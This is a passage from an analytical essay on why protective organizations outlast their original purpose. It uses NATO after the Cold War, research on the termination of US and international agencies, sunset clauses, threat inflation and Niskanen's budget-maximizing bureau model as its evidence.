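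Political scientists often explained NATO's survival by arguing that maintaining an institution is easier than building a new one, and that governments that scrap the old one may fail to agree on a replacement. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, found this explanation too simple. The Warsaw Pact had also been hard to build, yet it dissolved. Without an independent measure of an institution's value, scholars can only infer that states valued it from the fact that they kept it, which doesn't explain why they kept it.

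Wallander judges how well an institution can adapt by the kind of *assets* it has, meaning its rules, norms and procedures. A specific asset serves one relationship, place or purpose very well but adapts badly to anything else. A general asset is less efficient at any single job but can do many. For example, the American naval bases in the western Pacific would keep their value after the Cold War only if a new problem, such as China, arose in the same region, while an aircraft carrier could sail to wherever the problem was.

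Some of NATO's Cold War assets were specific to the Soviet threat. Its members kept large armies near the border between the two German states, ready to fight at short notice. They also kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe under a strategy called flexible response, which threatened to escalate a conventional war. Other assets dealt specifically with mistrust among the members. When West Germany joined in 1955, it agreed not to create a general staff, which in effect put its forces under NATO's commander and reassured its neighbors. Multinational units and civilian control of the armed forces were also meant to reassure members about one another.

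The general assets were more mundane. In the North Atlantic Council, member governments consulted one another and decided by consensus. SHAPE, a joint military headquarters, planned operations, while committees dealt with budgets, supplies and technical standards. The members had built much of this to counter the Soviet Union, but a headquarters that can move and supply a multinational army can also do so against a different enemy or to keep the peace.

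Wallander predicted that NATO's members would get rid of the assets specific to the Soviet threat, turn the general assets to new problems, and build new arrangements on the older methods for handling instability and mistrust. She said it would count against her argument if members reused the anti-Soviet assets for new problems, did not use the general ones, or built the new arrangements on some other basis.

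The military figures fit the first prediction well. Between 1990 and 1999 the United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the European members cut their own forces by more than 500,000. NATO reduced the nuclear weapons it deployed in Europe by 80 percent. In 1990, 70 to 90 percent of its units could be ready within about two days, but by 1999 only 35 to 60 percent could be ready within even thirty days. An organization trying to preserve everything it had would not have let this happen, though governments made the cuts to save money.

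For the other two predictions, Wallander relied mainly on documents and on interviews with 15 American officials who had worked on NATO's adaptation and one outside analyst. The officials repeatedly brought up the joint command, which one of them called "what NATO is". They also described small habits that made agreement easier. Under the "silence procedure", the secretary-general's office circulates a proposal and says it will go ahead unless a government objects. Governments dislike being the one to object, so the proposals tend to pass.

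Common standards had an equally practical use. In 1994 NATO opened a program of joint training with countries outside the alliance, including former Soviet allies. SHAPE at first hesitated to share specifications it had kept from those former Soviet allies for forty years. But joint exercises could not work if one army's fuel hoses did not fit another's nozzles, so SHAPE gradually released the specifications. Some of these partners were soon serving beside NATO troops in Bosnia.

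The theory does not explain the first few years. The officials Wallander used as sources agreed that until about 1993 NATO persisted through inertia, American determination and a general sense that it must not disappear. Its members discovered how useful the general assets were only when they tried them in Bosnia. Her evidence is limited because these officials were all American and most had helped carry out the policy they were explaining. She calls the study a preliminary test, and one surviving alliance cannot show whether an alliance without such assets would have died.

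Wallander and Waltz disagree less than they seem to. Wallander accepts that American power was necessary, but thinks that without NATO's existing structure the United States could not have created the new arrangements and might not have tried. She also doubts that American wishes can explain the wider pattern, because the European Union adapted impressively in the same decade while Washington was at best indifferent to it. This is a good objection to a general theory that the strongest state decides which institutions survive. It is a weaker objection to Waltz's claim about NATO, because the United States wanted the alliance to last and the alliance already had a useful structure.

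### Who proposed the new tasks

NATO's members announced a new purpose in stages. In London in 1990 they declared that they no longer considered the Soviet Union an adversary. The strategy they published in Rome the next year kept collective defense as the core purpose but added ethnic rivalries, territorial disputes, terrorism and the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to the alliance's concerns. It described the remaining risks as "multi-faceted in nature and multi-directional". This was close to goal succession, except that the members never gave up the old goal. The new description was also much harder to outgrow, because instability, unlike the Soviet Union, has no identifiable end date.

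The first large new task came from the wars in Yugoslavia, and NATO's military staff did not seek it. Wallander reports that political and military circles in member states were deeply reluctant to exchange collective defense for peace operations, which the alliance had never planned or practiced. Officers who had spent their careers preparing for a Soviet attack behaved rather like Merton's rule-followers. The United States held back as well. Governments turned to NATO after United Nations forces had failed to stop the attacks on civilians. NATO began enforcing a flight ban and a naval embargo in 1993, carried out air strikes in 1994 and 1995, and sent a large force to Bosnia after the peace agreement of November 1995. Waltz attributes the American change of mind to Senator Robert Dole, who was making Bosnia an issue in the coming presidential election, and to a wish to keep the leading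 position in Europe. The killing was real, and neither explanation involves officials in Brussels inventing a danger.

The members' armed forces were reluctant at first, but the training program with outside countries, which Washington had proposed, turned them into enthusiastic supporters. The officers had not sought the work, but many would now have been sorry to lose it. An observer who asks only who first proposed a task will miss this kind of attachment.

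The staff have a better claim to have started enlargement. The American Conservative traces the first hint to March 1992, when Secretary General Manfred Wörner declared that NATO's doors were open. The strongest pressure came from outside the alliance. *Don't Believe the Doomsayers*, in The National Interest, reports that Presidents Václav Havel of the Czech Republic and Lech Wałęsa of Poland made the case to President Bill Clinton in April 1993, seeking firm commitments that their countries would be brought into the main Western institutions. Waltz grants that Clinton and his advisers hoped to nurture young democracies. But he notes that Clinton promoted enlargement in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which had many voters of East European descent, and that American arms makers lobbied for it because new members would have to buy modern weapons. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined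 in 1999.

Before the summit that welcomed the three countries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the White House hoped a compelling new vision would win public support for continuing an alliance that critics considered "a costly bureaucratic anachronism". The vision would cover weapons of mass destruction, ethnic violence and regional conflicts. Here the government of NATO's most powerful member, rather than NATO itself, was presenting new dangers to its own voters, partly to keep the old organization alive.

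Terrorism is a mixed case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, NATO's members invoked Article 5 of the treaty for the first time. The article treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. George Robertson, then secretary general, pressed them to invoke it, so part of the initiative came from headquarters. This brought NATO less work than he might have hoped. As Hellmann notes, the United States relied largely on its own forces and on bilateral contributions in Afghanistan, and many observers saw this as a sign that NATO was becoming marginal. The secretary general could help put terrorism on the agenda, but he could not make the strongest member use NATO to fight it.

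In 2003 NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan, after Germany and the Netherlands, which were then leading it, asked for help. The mission ended with the Taliban's victory in 2021. NATO's magazine concedes that Afghanistan shows a new task does not guarantee the right result. Assets that transfer well can also lead an organization to take on work at which it fails, because the ability to move and command troops is not evidence that a war can be won.

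So most of the new tasks came from members or from countries that wanted to join. NATO's staff encouraged some and resisted others. This is weak evidence for premise 2 if the premise means that officials hunt for dangers. Premise 3 was also less likely to hold at NATO, because the larger members had their own intelligence services and defense ministries and did not depend on the staff to tell them what was dangerous.

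Self-interest could still have played a part inside the member governments. Wallander observes that NATO had shaped departments and procedures in their foreign and defense ministries, and that thousands of their officers had served at its headquarters. A ministry that advised its government to keep NATO was also defending some of its own posts and procedures. McCalla shows that the officials in Brussels could not have saved the alliance alone, but they may not have needed to if officials in every member government also had a stake in it.

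### Two alliances that ended

The Warsaw Pact is the best comparison because it lost its purpose at the same time as NATO. Its members had a joint command under Soviet officers and largely common equipment. In principle, some of these were the kind of general assets that Wallander credits with NATO's survival. But Soviet-led forces had invaded Czechoslovakia, a member, in 1968, and the governments that replaced the Communists in 1989 and 1990 did not want to find new uses for such an alliance. They and Moscow dissolved it in 1991, and the wishes of its staff made no visible difference.

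Rafferty's model in *Alliances as Institutions* (2000) can accommodate both outcomes. She compares NATO, the Warsaw Pact, SEATO and the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and predicts an alliance's fate from how well its members think it performs and how strong its shared norms are. If performance is satisfactory and norms are strong, members expand the alliance's work. If performance is satisfactory but norms are weak, they leave it as it is. If performance is poor but norms are strong, loyalty leads them to save what they can by reducing its scope. If both are poor, they leave. The model implies that members must value the relationship as well as have useful procedures. *Why NATO Endures* similarly argues that NATO has hidden strengths as an alliance of democracies whose members encourage one another to grow stronger, whereas members of older alliances often feared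 their partners.

The United States, Britain, France and five other countries formed the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) in 1954 to resist communism in the region. It had a secretariat in Bangkok but, unlike NATO, no standing forces or joint command. Pakistan left, France stopped taking part, and the rest closed the organization in 1977. The threat was arguably greater than ever by then, since Communist forces had won in Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos two years earlier.

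SEATO therefore fits Wallander's theory in one respect, because it had few assets that anyone could reuse. It also shows that American membership does not keep an alliance alive after American interest has faded. NATO differed from the other two alliances in its organizational structure, in how freely its members belonged and in how much the United States cared about it, and three cases are too few to show which difference was decisive. The comparison does show that principals can close a security organization that has a permanent staff.

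### When the old threat came back

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full invasion in February 2022. Two months later, an article in NATO's magazine said the invasion had "reaffirmed NATO's worth". NATO's own magazine could be expected to publish that view, but the argument is serious. NATO had reinforced its eastern members after 2014 and again in 2022, and the article argues that no other body could have done so.

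NATO took years to build. Its founders signed the treaty in 1949, but they set up the joint headquarters only in 1951, after the Korean War frightened them into it, and they developed their habits of consultation over decades. If Europeans had dissolved NATO in 1991, they would have had to start again in the middle of a crisis, perhaps while arguing about who should lead. Wallander found that the United States stayed committed to NATO in the 1990s partly because it was unwilling to accept even a small risk that Russia would become a threat again. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, applied to join within three months of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

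Critics reply that NATO's expansion helped create the threat that now seems to justify it. More than twenty years before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Waltz predicted that enlargement would draw new lines across Europe, alienate the countries left outside, weaken Russian liberals and push Russia toward China. He saw "no logical stopping place west of Russia". Many Russians believed that NATO had broken promises made in 1990 and 1991 not to admit former Warsaw Pact members, and they feared that former Soviet republics would be next. In 2008 NATO's leaders declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, without giving either country a date or any protection in the meantime. In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO rule out further enlargement and pull its forces back from the countries that had joined since 1997.

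Waltz deserves some credit, since much of what he predicted did happen. But a Russia bent on controlling its neighbors would have produced much the same record. President Vladimir Putin had argued in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which is a reason to want Ukraine whatever NATO does. The danger was also visible before anyone had proposed to enlarge the alliance. In 1990, Mearsheimer warned that a Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe "hardly guarantees a permanent exit". He quoted a member of Mikhail Gorbachev's negotiating team who saw in the Soviet Union the same explosive mixture of great-power humiliation, economic trouble and rising nationalism as in Germany in the 1930s.

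Supporters of enlargement can add that Russia invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside the alliance, and has not invaded any member. Critics can answer that NATO's 2008 promise of membership to those two countries gave Russia a motive to act before they joined. Nobody can observe a Europe in which NATO stopped at its 1990 borders, and the evidence does not show how much enlargement contributed.

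One can think that keeping NATO was wise but enlarging it was not, since members could have kept the command, the standards and the consultation without admitting anyone. NATO would then have been close to a pure reserve, an organization that people maintain in case an old danger returns. If, to use invented figures, the danger has a 2 percent chance of returning in any year, and having an organization ready would then save $100 billion, the reserve is worth paying up to $2 billion a year for, minus the cost of any harm it does in the meantime.

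The cuts of the 1990s show that a reserve can be much smaller than the original. Members gave up most of the forces they had kept ready for a Soviet attack, but kept the parts of the alliance that take longest to build. NATO was never purely a reserve, though. Its supporters did not expect voters to pay indefinitely for an alliance that only waited, so they looked for things it could do. If enlargement did help provoke Russia, this search for a purpose raised the risk that the reserve was meant to guard against. People who want to keep a protective organization for emergencies also have to weigh the harm it could do in the quiet years.

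The invasion restored NATO's original purpose but did not secure its future. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, and in June 2025 the members agreed to raise defense and related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035. Over the same period the United States became a less certain ally. In January 2026 President Donald Trump threatened several European members with tariffs over Greenland, a territory of NATO member Denmark, then withdrew the threat after talks with NATO's secretary general. By 2026 NATO had the obvious enemy it lacked in the 1990s, but no longer had the strong American support of that decade. Walt's 1990 forecast implies that a renewed Russian threat should hold the alliance together, but on Waltz's later account, NATO could still decline if Washington stopped wanting it.

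## How often public bodies outlast their purpose

The March of Dimes and NATO are famous because they survived, so they cannot show how common survival is. To measure that, researchers have to start with a full list of organizations and follow them all, including the forgotten ones.

Even a full list does not quite test premise 1, because it shows how many organizations survived but not how hard their staff tried to keep them going. Most lists also don't separate agencies that had outlived their purpose from those that still had work to do.

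### Counting the agencies that died

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed the agencies within the American executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen report in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010) that only 15 percent had disappeared. That is about 0.3 percent a year.

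Kaufman's method favored durable agencies. An agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 would appear on neither of his lists. The War Production Board, which controlled much of American industry during the Second World War, was created and abolished between his two dates. He also left out independent agencies, which may be easier to close than those inside a department, and many of the agencies he included performed basic functions that a government can hardly stop performing. Kaufman said that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

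Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, dealt with the main problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to list federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions, research institutions and bodies shared with other countries. Of the remaining 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

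Lewis counted most of these agencies as terminated, but he defined the term broadly. He included agencies that the government had abolished along with all their functions, and agencies whose name, location and functions had all changed, even though their staff and some of their functions continued. He excluded agencies that had only changed their names or moved whole into a larger agency.

Lewis mentions three agencies that ended in 1995, and they differed in how much survived. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service stopped being an independent agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the United States Geological Survey. Congress also abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board.

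An agency's ending would reassure someone worried about its powers only if those powers ended too. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it. He does not report how many of the 251 agencies lost their functions as well as their names. The share whose powers ended with them must be lower than 59 percent, and could be much lower.

*Organizational Demography* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compared eleven studies of public organizations. On average, 54 percent of the organizations ended during the period studied, or about 1.5 percent a year, but the annual rates ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 percent. Scholars disagree about what counts as an ending. Some include almost any political intervention. They would count the Dutch government's 1998 decision to rename its air traffic control agency, because the new name signaled a more international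 role. Others count an ending only when the organization no longer exists in any form.

The measured death rate of public bodies depends on whether an organization whose work changes greatly still counts as the same organization. The Tennessee Valley Authority began in 1933 with flood control among its main tasks and became a large producer of nuclear power. A researcher could record it as one organization that found new work, or as the death of one organization and the birth of another. A high death rate may therefore include some organizations that adapted very well.

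Lewis studied what makes agencies more likely to be terminated. Researchers usually report such results as a *hazard ratio*, which is how many times higher the chance of termination in a given year is for one group of agencies than for another. The ratio was about 1.67 for agencies under a president from a different party than the one in office when they were created. If one party controlled both the presidency and Congress when an agency was created, and the other party later controlled both, the hazard more than tripled. War more than doubled it, since presidents reorganize the government to fight. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by the executive.

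Lewis's results suggest that agencies often die because their opponents come to power. But none of his variables measures whether an agency had finished its work, so his results cannot show how much finishing affects whether an agency survives.

### When agencies are most at risk

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts near zero, rises as bad news accumulates, and then falls. When politicians create an agency, they cannot be sure that it will be competent or do what they want, and they learn mainly from rare, conspicuous events such as scandals and disasters. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, they wait until the evidence against it is strong. The risk eventually falls because some agencies never fail often enough to be worth closing. Political scientists had long assumed instead that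 an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and becomes safer every year as it gathers allies.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on Lewis's data, after removing temporary agencies and a few that he had misclassified. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 had ended. The risk of ending did rise and then fall, but the article gives the peak as five years in the abstract and twelve in the conclusion. Their fitted curves peak between those ages, while separate estimates for each year are highest at years two and five. The safest conclusion is that the risk peaked sometime in the first dozen years.

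An agency created to fight a danger that lasted 20 years would already be past its most vulnerable age when the danger ended. This is consistent with the fear that old agencies are hard to remove, but the average risk of closure can fall with age even if no individual agency becomes harder to close. Suppose half of all new agencies are fragile, with a 10 percent chance of ending every year, and half are sturdy, with a 1 percent chance. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent. After 20 years most of the fragile agencies have closed, and the average among the survivors is about 2.2 percent.

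Carpenter and Lewis also found that closures were less common when the federal deficit was large, even though politicians often say they are closing agencies to save money. They think this is because the costs come first. A government may have to pay severance, move programs elsewhere and offer something to the agency's supporters, while the savings come later or never. When Republicans proposed abolishing the Department of Energy in the 1990s, Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that most of its programs would have to continue anyway. She had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but she could cite a Congressional Budget Office study of an earlier plan, which had found that eliminating her office and staff would save only $3.5 million.

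### Agencies whose problem went away

Federal bodies created during the Great Depression provide the closest thing to a direct test of what happens when a purpose ends. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen followed 63 that began during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. About half lasted no more than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007.

Eight of the 63 New Deal bodies were relief organizations, which dealt with the poverty and mass unemployment of the early 1930s. They lasted 8.1 years on average, and the others 31.3. At first they were less likely to be closed than other New Deal bodies, but after about five years they were more likely to be. Boin and colleagues think that these organizations lost their reason to exist when the emergency subsided. Formal closing dates seem to have had little to do with their shorter lifespans.

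Their closure did not require hostile politicians either. Of all the New Deal bodies that ended, 83 percent did so while Democrats, the party that had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. This is some of the best evidence that principals do not nearly always keep an emergency body going. But eight organizations is a very small sample, and the circumstances were unusual. The Second World War gave the unemployed jobs and the government an urgent use for the money. Anyone could also see that unemployment had fallen, whatever the relief officials said.

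### Whether a new mission protects an agency

If organizations survive by taking up new purposes, those that change their missions should live longer. Much of the literature on public administration assumes that they do. But organizational ecologists, who study how populations of organizations grow and shrink, argue that change is risky because it takes resources, often comes too late, and makes an organization look unreliable.

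*Does organizational adaptation really matter* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) tested both ideas on 142 independent US government agencies over the period 1933 to 2011. Of these, 74 ended, a rate of about 1.5 percent a year. Every agency described its purposes each year in the *Government Manual*, and the researchers counted how many it had added or removed since the previous year's entry. They found 1,029 minor changes, affecting a single purpose, and 153 major ones, affecting two or more. Forty-two agencies never changed their missions, and 13 changed them at least 20 times.

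Adding purposes, removing them or leaving the mission unchanged had no significant effect on how long an agency survived.

Timing seemed to matter more. The researchers recorded when lawmakers intervened in each agency and whether the agency changed its mission shortly before or after. They used one statistical model for changes within a year of an intervention and another for changes within two years.

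| When the agency changed its mission | Hazard ratio for termination |
|---|---|
| Two years before an intervention | 4.1 |
| One year before | 7.4 |
| In the same year | 3.6 or 8.8, depending on the model |
| One year after | 0.23 (weak evidence) |
| Two years after | 0.12 |

An agency with an average risk of being abolished, 1.5 percent a year, would face a risk of about 11 percent if it changed its mission a year before lawmakers acted, and about 0.2 percent if it changed two years after they acted. Boin and colleagues suggest that an unprompted change attracts political attention and makes an agency look troubled. They advise agencies that want to survive to wait for clear orders.

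These ratios depend on a small number of events. Of the researchers' 4,885 yearly observations of agencies, only about 50 involved a mission change one year before an intervention, and about 60 involved a mission change two years after an intervention. The average closure rate is about one in 60 observations, so a single closure more or less could change the lowest ratio a great deal.

The risk of closure may also lead an agency to change its mission, rather than the change creating the risk. The leaders of an agency in trouble often know that lawmakers are discussing its future, and they may rewrite its mission in the hope of saving it. If lawmakers close it anyway, the new mission will appear to have contributed to the closure, even though it was a response to the threat. The low ratio for later changes raises a similar problem. An agency that adapts two years after an intervention has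 already survived the intervention, and lawmakers who give an agency new duties usually intend to keep it. Boin and colleagues did not measure each agency's political support, which could explain both when it changed and whether it survived.

The researchers also acknowledge that mission statements can differ from conduct. An agency can rewrite its directory entry while its staff carry on as before, or take up entirely new work without changing the entry. If the invented flood agency's legal mission were to "protect the valley from water", it could turn from river floods to dam failure under the same mission. The study would miss that change, although it is what premise 2 predicts.

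The study still weakens a simple version of the argument, in which officials announce a new purpose and those they answer to reward them by keeping the organization going longer. It fits better with what happened at NATO, where member governments decided which new tasks the alliance would take on. But it does not measure threat inflation. An agency that kept its budget by exaggerating a danger within its existing mission would appear in the data as an ordinary survivor.

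### How much a closing date changes the odds

A *sunset clause* ends a body or power at a set date, or when it reaches a goal, unless someone renews it. Boin, Kofman and colleagues used a broad definition that also included a fixed lifetime budget. In their basic model, agencies that began with such a clause were terminated at about 2.8 times the rate of those without one (the hazard ratio).

By a rough calculation, if 1.5 percent of agencies end each year, about 86 percent survive ten years (0.985¹⁰) and about 64 percent survive 30. With a sunset clause, the yearly risk is 2.8 times as high, or 4.2 percent, so about 65 percent survive ten years (0.958¹⁰) and about 28 percent survive 30.

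The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every age, which Carpenter and Lewis's results contradict. It also starts from the average for all agencies, which already includes some with sunset clauses. Correcting for this changes estimated ten-year survival to about 88 percent without a clause and 69 percent with one. The uncertainty in the hazard ratio matters more. Only 17 agencies had a clause, and given the reported margin of error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5.7.

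About two-thirds of agencies with a sunset clause would still exist after ten years, which is perhaps the most surprising result. Some clauses may have allowed more than ten years, and some agencies may not have reached their goals, but others outlived their closing dates. The 11 New Deal bodies that began with a sunset clause did not end significantly sooner than the rest. Boin and colleagues suggest that an agency may persuade its patrons to extend its life, or that a closing date may encourage staff to make themselves indispensable. They add that critics may leave an agency alone because they expect it to disappear.

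The sunset clause may not cause the higher death rate, either. Legislators tend to write closing dates for bodies they already regard as temporary, and many of those would have closed anyway. Lewis's estimates imply a hazard ratio of about 3.7 for agencies that were temporary by design, which is close to the 2.8 for sunset clauses, and both may reflect the founders' intentions. If so, adding a closing date to a body its founders wanted to keep would raise its risk of closing by less than the ratio of 2.8 suggests.

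### International organizations

International organizations also have a reputation for lasting forever, and scholars have often tried to explain why they last by studying the survivors. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations*, criticizes the large literature on NATO for rarely comparing it with alliances that dissolved after their enemies were gone. She counts 561 intergovernmental organizations created between 1815 and 2006, of which 216, or about 39 percent, no longer exist.

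These organizations tended to end around wars and economic crises. Those that were young, had few members or lacked a strong central structure were the most likely to end. Those that did technical work, such as setting standards for post or measurements, were safer. Security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones.

This counts against the view that protective bodies are especially good at surviving. But it is only weak evidence that states close them when the danger has passed, because a war may destroy a security organization by turning its members against one another when the danger is greater than ever. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also explains that technical bodies last because states build their own systems around common standards, which makes changing them expensive, and because states need the mail delivered whatever happens in politics.

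When an international organization dies, another often takes over its work, as happens with American agencies. In nearly half of the deaths since 1815, another organization replaced the one that ended, merged with it or absorbed it. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organizations are much less likely to dissolve than minor ones, and identifies only 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

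A count of deaths also misses organizations that exist but do very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie* (Gray 2018) covers international economic organizations since 1950 that had a permanent office and staff. To count as alive, an organization had to meet at least once a year and make some progress toward its goals. About 52 percent did. Another 38 percent were "zombies", which kept their offices open and met fairly regularly but made little progress. About 10 percent were dead.

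Gray attributes the differences to staff. An organization is more likely to stay active if its secretariat can attract talented people and make policy with some independence. Most zombies had not finished their work, so they fit goal displacement better than the successful reinvention described in premise 2. They show that principals may tolerate an organization for years without believing in it, perhaps because closing it would take more effort than ignoring it.

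A few organizations found a new danger to address. Fifteen West African states founded the Economic Community of West African States in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it achieved little in trade. In 1990 it intervened in Liberia's civil war, and it later developed what many consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. The war was real, and the organization's weak record on trade does not show that it was wrong to respond. In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray allows for such cases by treating "change" as a separate state, alongside life, stagnation, and decline or death.

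### Three bodies that closed with the job done

The statistics contain little information about finished work, so examples of bodies that did finish are useful. One ran a war economy, another cleaned up a banking crisis and a third eradicated a disease.

Roosevelt created the War Production Board by executive order in January 1942. It decided which factories could have scarce materials such as steel and rubber, and it could forbid them to make civilian goods. Within weeks it had stopped production of cars for private buyers. In 1944 its own chairman, Donald Nelson, tried to loosen the controls by letting some factories return to civilian work, but the armed services argued for keeping them because the war was not yet won.

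The board began lifting many of its controls within days of Japan's surrender in August 1945, and President Harry Truman closed it that November. A smaller agency took over the remaining controls, mainly to deal with continuing shortages. It lasted until December 1946, when Truman merged it into another temporary office.

Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, had failed. Its job was to take over the failed institutions and sell their assets. It dealt with 747 institutions, which held about $394 billion. Lewis uses it as an example of an agency with a limited task and a limited life.

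The law required the corporation to close by the end of 1996. Congress later set the date a year earlier, and the corporation closed on December 31, 1995. Congress also twice extended the period in which the corporation could take over newly failed institutions. Its job therefore grew despite the closing date, but the date forced Congress to decide openly how much more the corporation should do. The remaining assets and work went to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a permanent agency that also took back many of the staff.

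The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. To be declared free of the disease, a country had to go at least two years without a case while keeping up a search good enough to find one. Visiting commissions then checked the evidence. In December 1979 a global commission, most of whose members came from outside WHO, concluded that smallpox was gone, and WHO's member states accepted the finding in May 1980.

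The smallpox eradication programme had a plausible new threat to work on. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after catching the virus in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus, and a government or terrorist group might use it as a weapon. WHO restricted which laboratories could hold the virus, kept a reserve of vaccine and investigated suspected cases, but it did not keep the whole eradication programme going. Governments stopped routine vaccination, and many of the staff moved to other work, including WHO's wider immunization programme.

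Outsiders could see for themselves when each of the three bodies had finished its work: Japan had surrendered, failed lenders had been sold or closed, and search teams could find no more smallpox. The bodies' staff also had somewhere to go. Many senior officials at the War Production Board were businessmen on leave, some still on their companies' payrolls, and the other two bodies could return people to a larger organization. In each case, another institution could take over any remaining tasks.

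People outside these bodies also had reasons to want them to end. Manufacturers wanted to sell cars and refrigerators again, Congress wanted to stop paying for the banking crisis, and governments could save money by ending vaccination against a disease that no longer existed. Only the Resolution Trust Corporation had a closing date in law, so a sunset clause was not essential.

These cases were chosen because they closed, so they are as selective as the famous survivors. Testing whether a clear ending makes closure likely would also require looking for bodies that carried on after their purpose had clearly ended, such as the federal helium reserve. The United States set it up in the 1920s to supply airships, and the navy retired its last airship in 1962. By then rocket programs and laboratories had found uses for the gas, and for decades too few people had a strong enough reason to close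 the reserve. Congress did not vote to wind it down until the 1990s.

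## Threat inflation by agencies with something to lose

Counting closed agencies cannot show whether agencies inflate threats, so defenders of premise 3 need different evidence. They have to find agencies that controlled the information about a danger and overstated the danger when their funding or powers were at stake.

### What counts as inflation

Threat inflation is defined by comparison with a disinterested analysis, but the people who know most about a danger usually have a stake in it. In Thrall and Cramer's summary, realists add that several interpretations of a threat are often plausible at the time, so what looks like inflation may be an ordinary disagreement about how much weight to give the worst case.

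Investigators can look for signs of threat inflation even without a perfectly disinterested analyst. They can compare an agency's public statements with what its staff wrote to one another in the same month, or with the views of people who saw the same evidence and had nothing to gain. They can also check whether the agency changed its estimates when its needs shifted but the evidence stayed the same.

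Officials can exaggerate a threat without lying. An official who describes one real and gruesome murder by a drug user, and leaves out that hardly any users commit murder, has said nothing false. Benjamin Friedman writes in a Cato Institute chapter on American threat inflation that leaders often exaggerate this way, by highlighting a dangerous possibility and omitting its probability. He compares it to warning someone on a beginners' ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. Inventing a threat outright is probably rarer, because a real but remote danger is much easier to defend under questioning.

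Stressing a serious danger to get people to act is not inflation either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes this distinction in a paper on how leaders use threats to win support for policies on China and climate change. The paper also describes how people who raise an alarm can lose control of it. The Truman administration emphasized the global nature of the communist threat, which helped Senator Joseph McCarthy rise to power, and political opponents then unfairly targeted members of that administration.

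### Why nobody answers the alarm

Friedman's explanation starts with the observation that a protection program's benefits go to a few people while its costs are spread across all taxpayers, so only the beneficiaries organize. If a program costs $300 million a year in a country with 150 million taxpayers, each of them pays $2. Nobody will read threat assessments to save $2, let alone organize a campaign. But 2,000 people may owe their jobs to the program, which gives them good reason to study the subject, hire experts and lobby.

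That side also has most of the information, an imbalance economists call *information asymmetry*. Few people can afford the equipment to find out where a foreign country keeps its missiles, and secrecy rules hide much of what the government learns. Voters and journalists therefore depend on the government, or on analysts with ties to it, to tell them how dangerous the world is.

Friedman thinks elected politicians usually have little reason to challenge the agencies. Members of Congress tend to join the defense committees because their state or district has a base or a factory, and they rarely attack the threat claims that justify one another's projects. A president has limited time and needs the agencies' cooperation. Once the president has signed a budget, the easiest way to defend it is to repeat the agencies' arguments for it.

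When a danger fades, the jobs and factories built to meet it remain. Friedman expects security agencies to look for new enemies, preferably ones that suit their existing training and hierarchy. He adds that because the threat's disappearance endangers these interests, it "may even increase their output of hype". If so, an agency's warnings are least reliable when its principals are deciding whether they still need it, which would be important support for premise 3. But Friedman infers this from his theory and does not measure it. He also cautions that people often resist such incentives, which create tendencies rather than laws.

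The theory also predicts that the government may do very little about a danger if dealing with it would impose heavy costs on a few people and help everyone else only slightly. If both the costs and the benefits are concentrated, each side has a reason to pay for information, and the public should hear a more balanced debate.

### The bureau that wants a bigger budget

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the Defense Department, built a mathematical model of the self-interested agency in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He concluded that most government bureaus are too large and exploit the legislatures that fund them.

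Miller and Moe (1983) set out Niskanen's model in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* before criticizing it. A bureau supplies a quantity Q of some service, such as inspections. The legislature values the service at aQ − bQ², so each extra inspection is worth less than the one before. Supplying it costs cQ + dQ², so each extra inspection costs more than the one before, and only the bureau knows these costs. The legislature reveals the most it would pay for each quantity. The head of the bureau then picks the quantity that brings the largest budget, provided that budget covers the cost of supplying it.

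Suppose a is 100, c is 20, and b and d are both 1, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Society gains most from 20 inspections, which are worth $1.6 million and cost $800,000. The bureau will promise 40, which are worth $2.4 million and cost $2.4 million. This triples its budget and leaves society with no net gain. Whenever cost limits the bureau in this model, it supplies (a − c)/(b + d) inspections, exactly twice the best number. If inspections were much cheaper, it would stop at a/2b, or 50 inspections, because the legislature would pay less in total for any more. It could then spend the leftover money on things like unnecessary staff.

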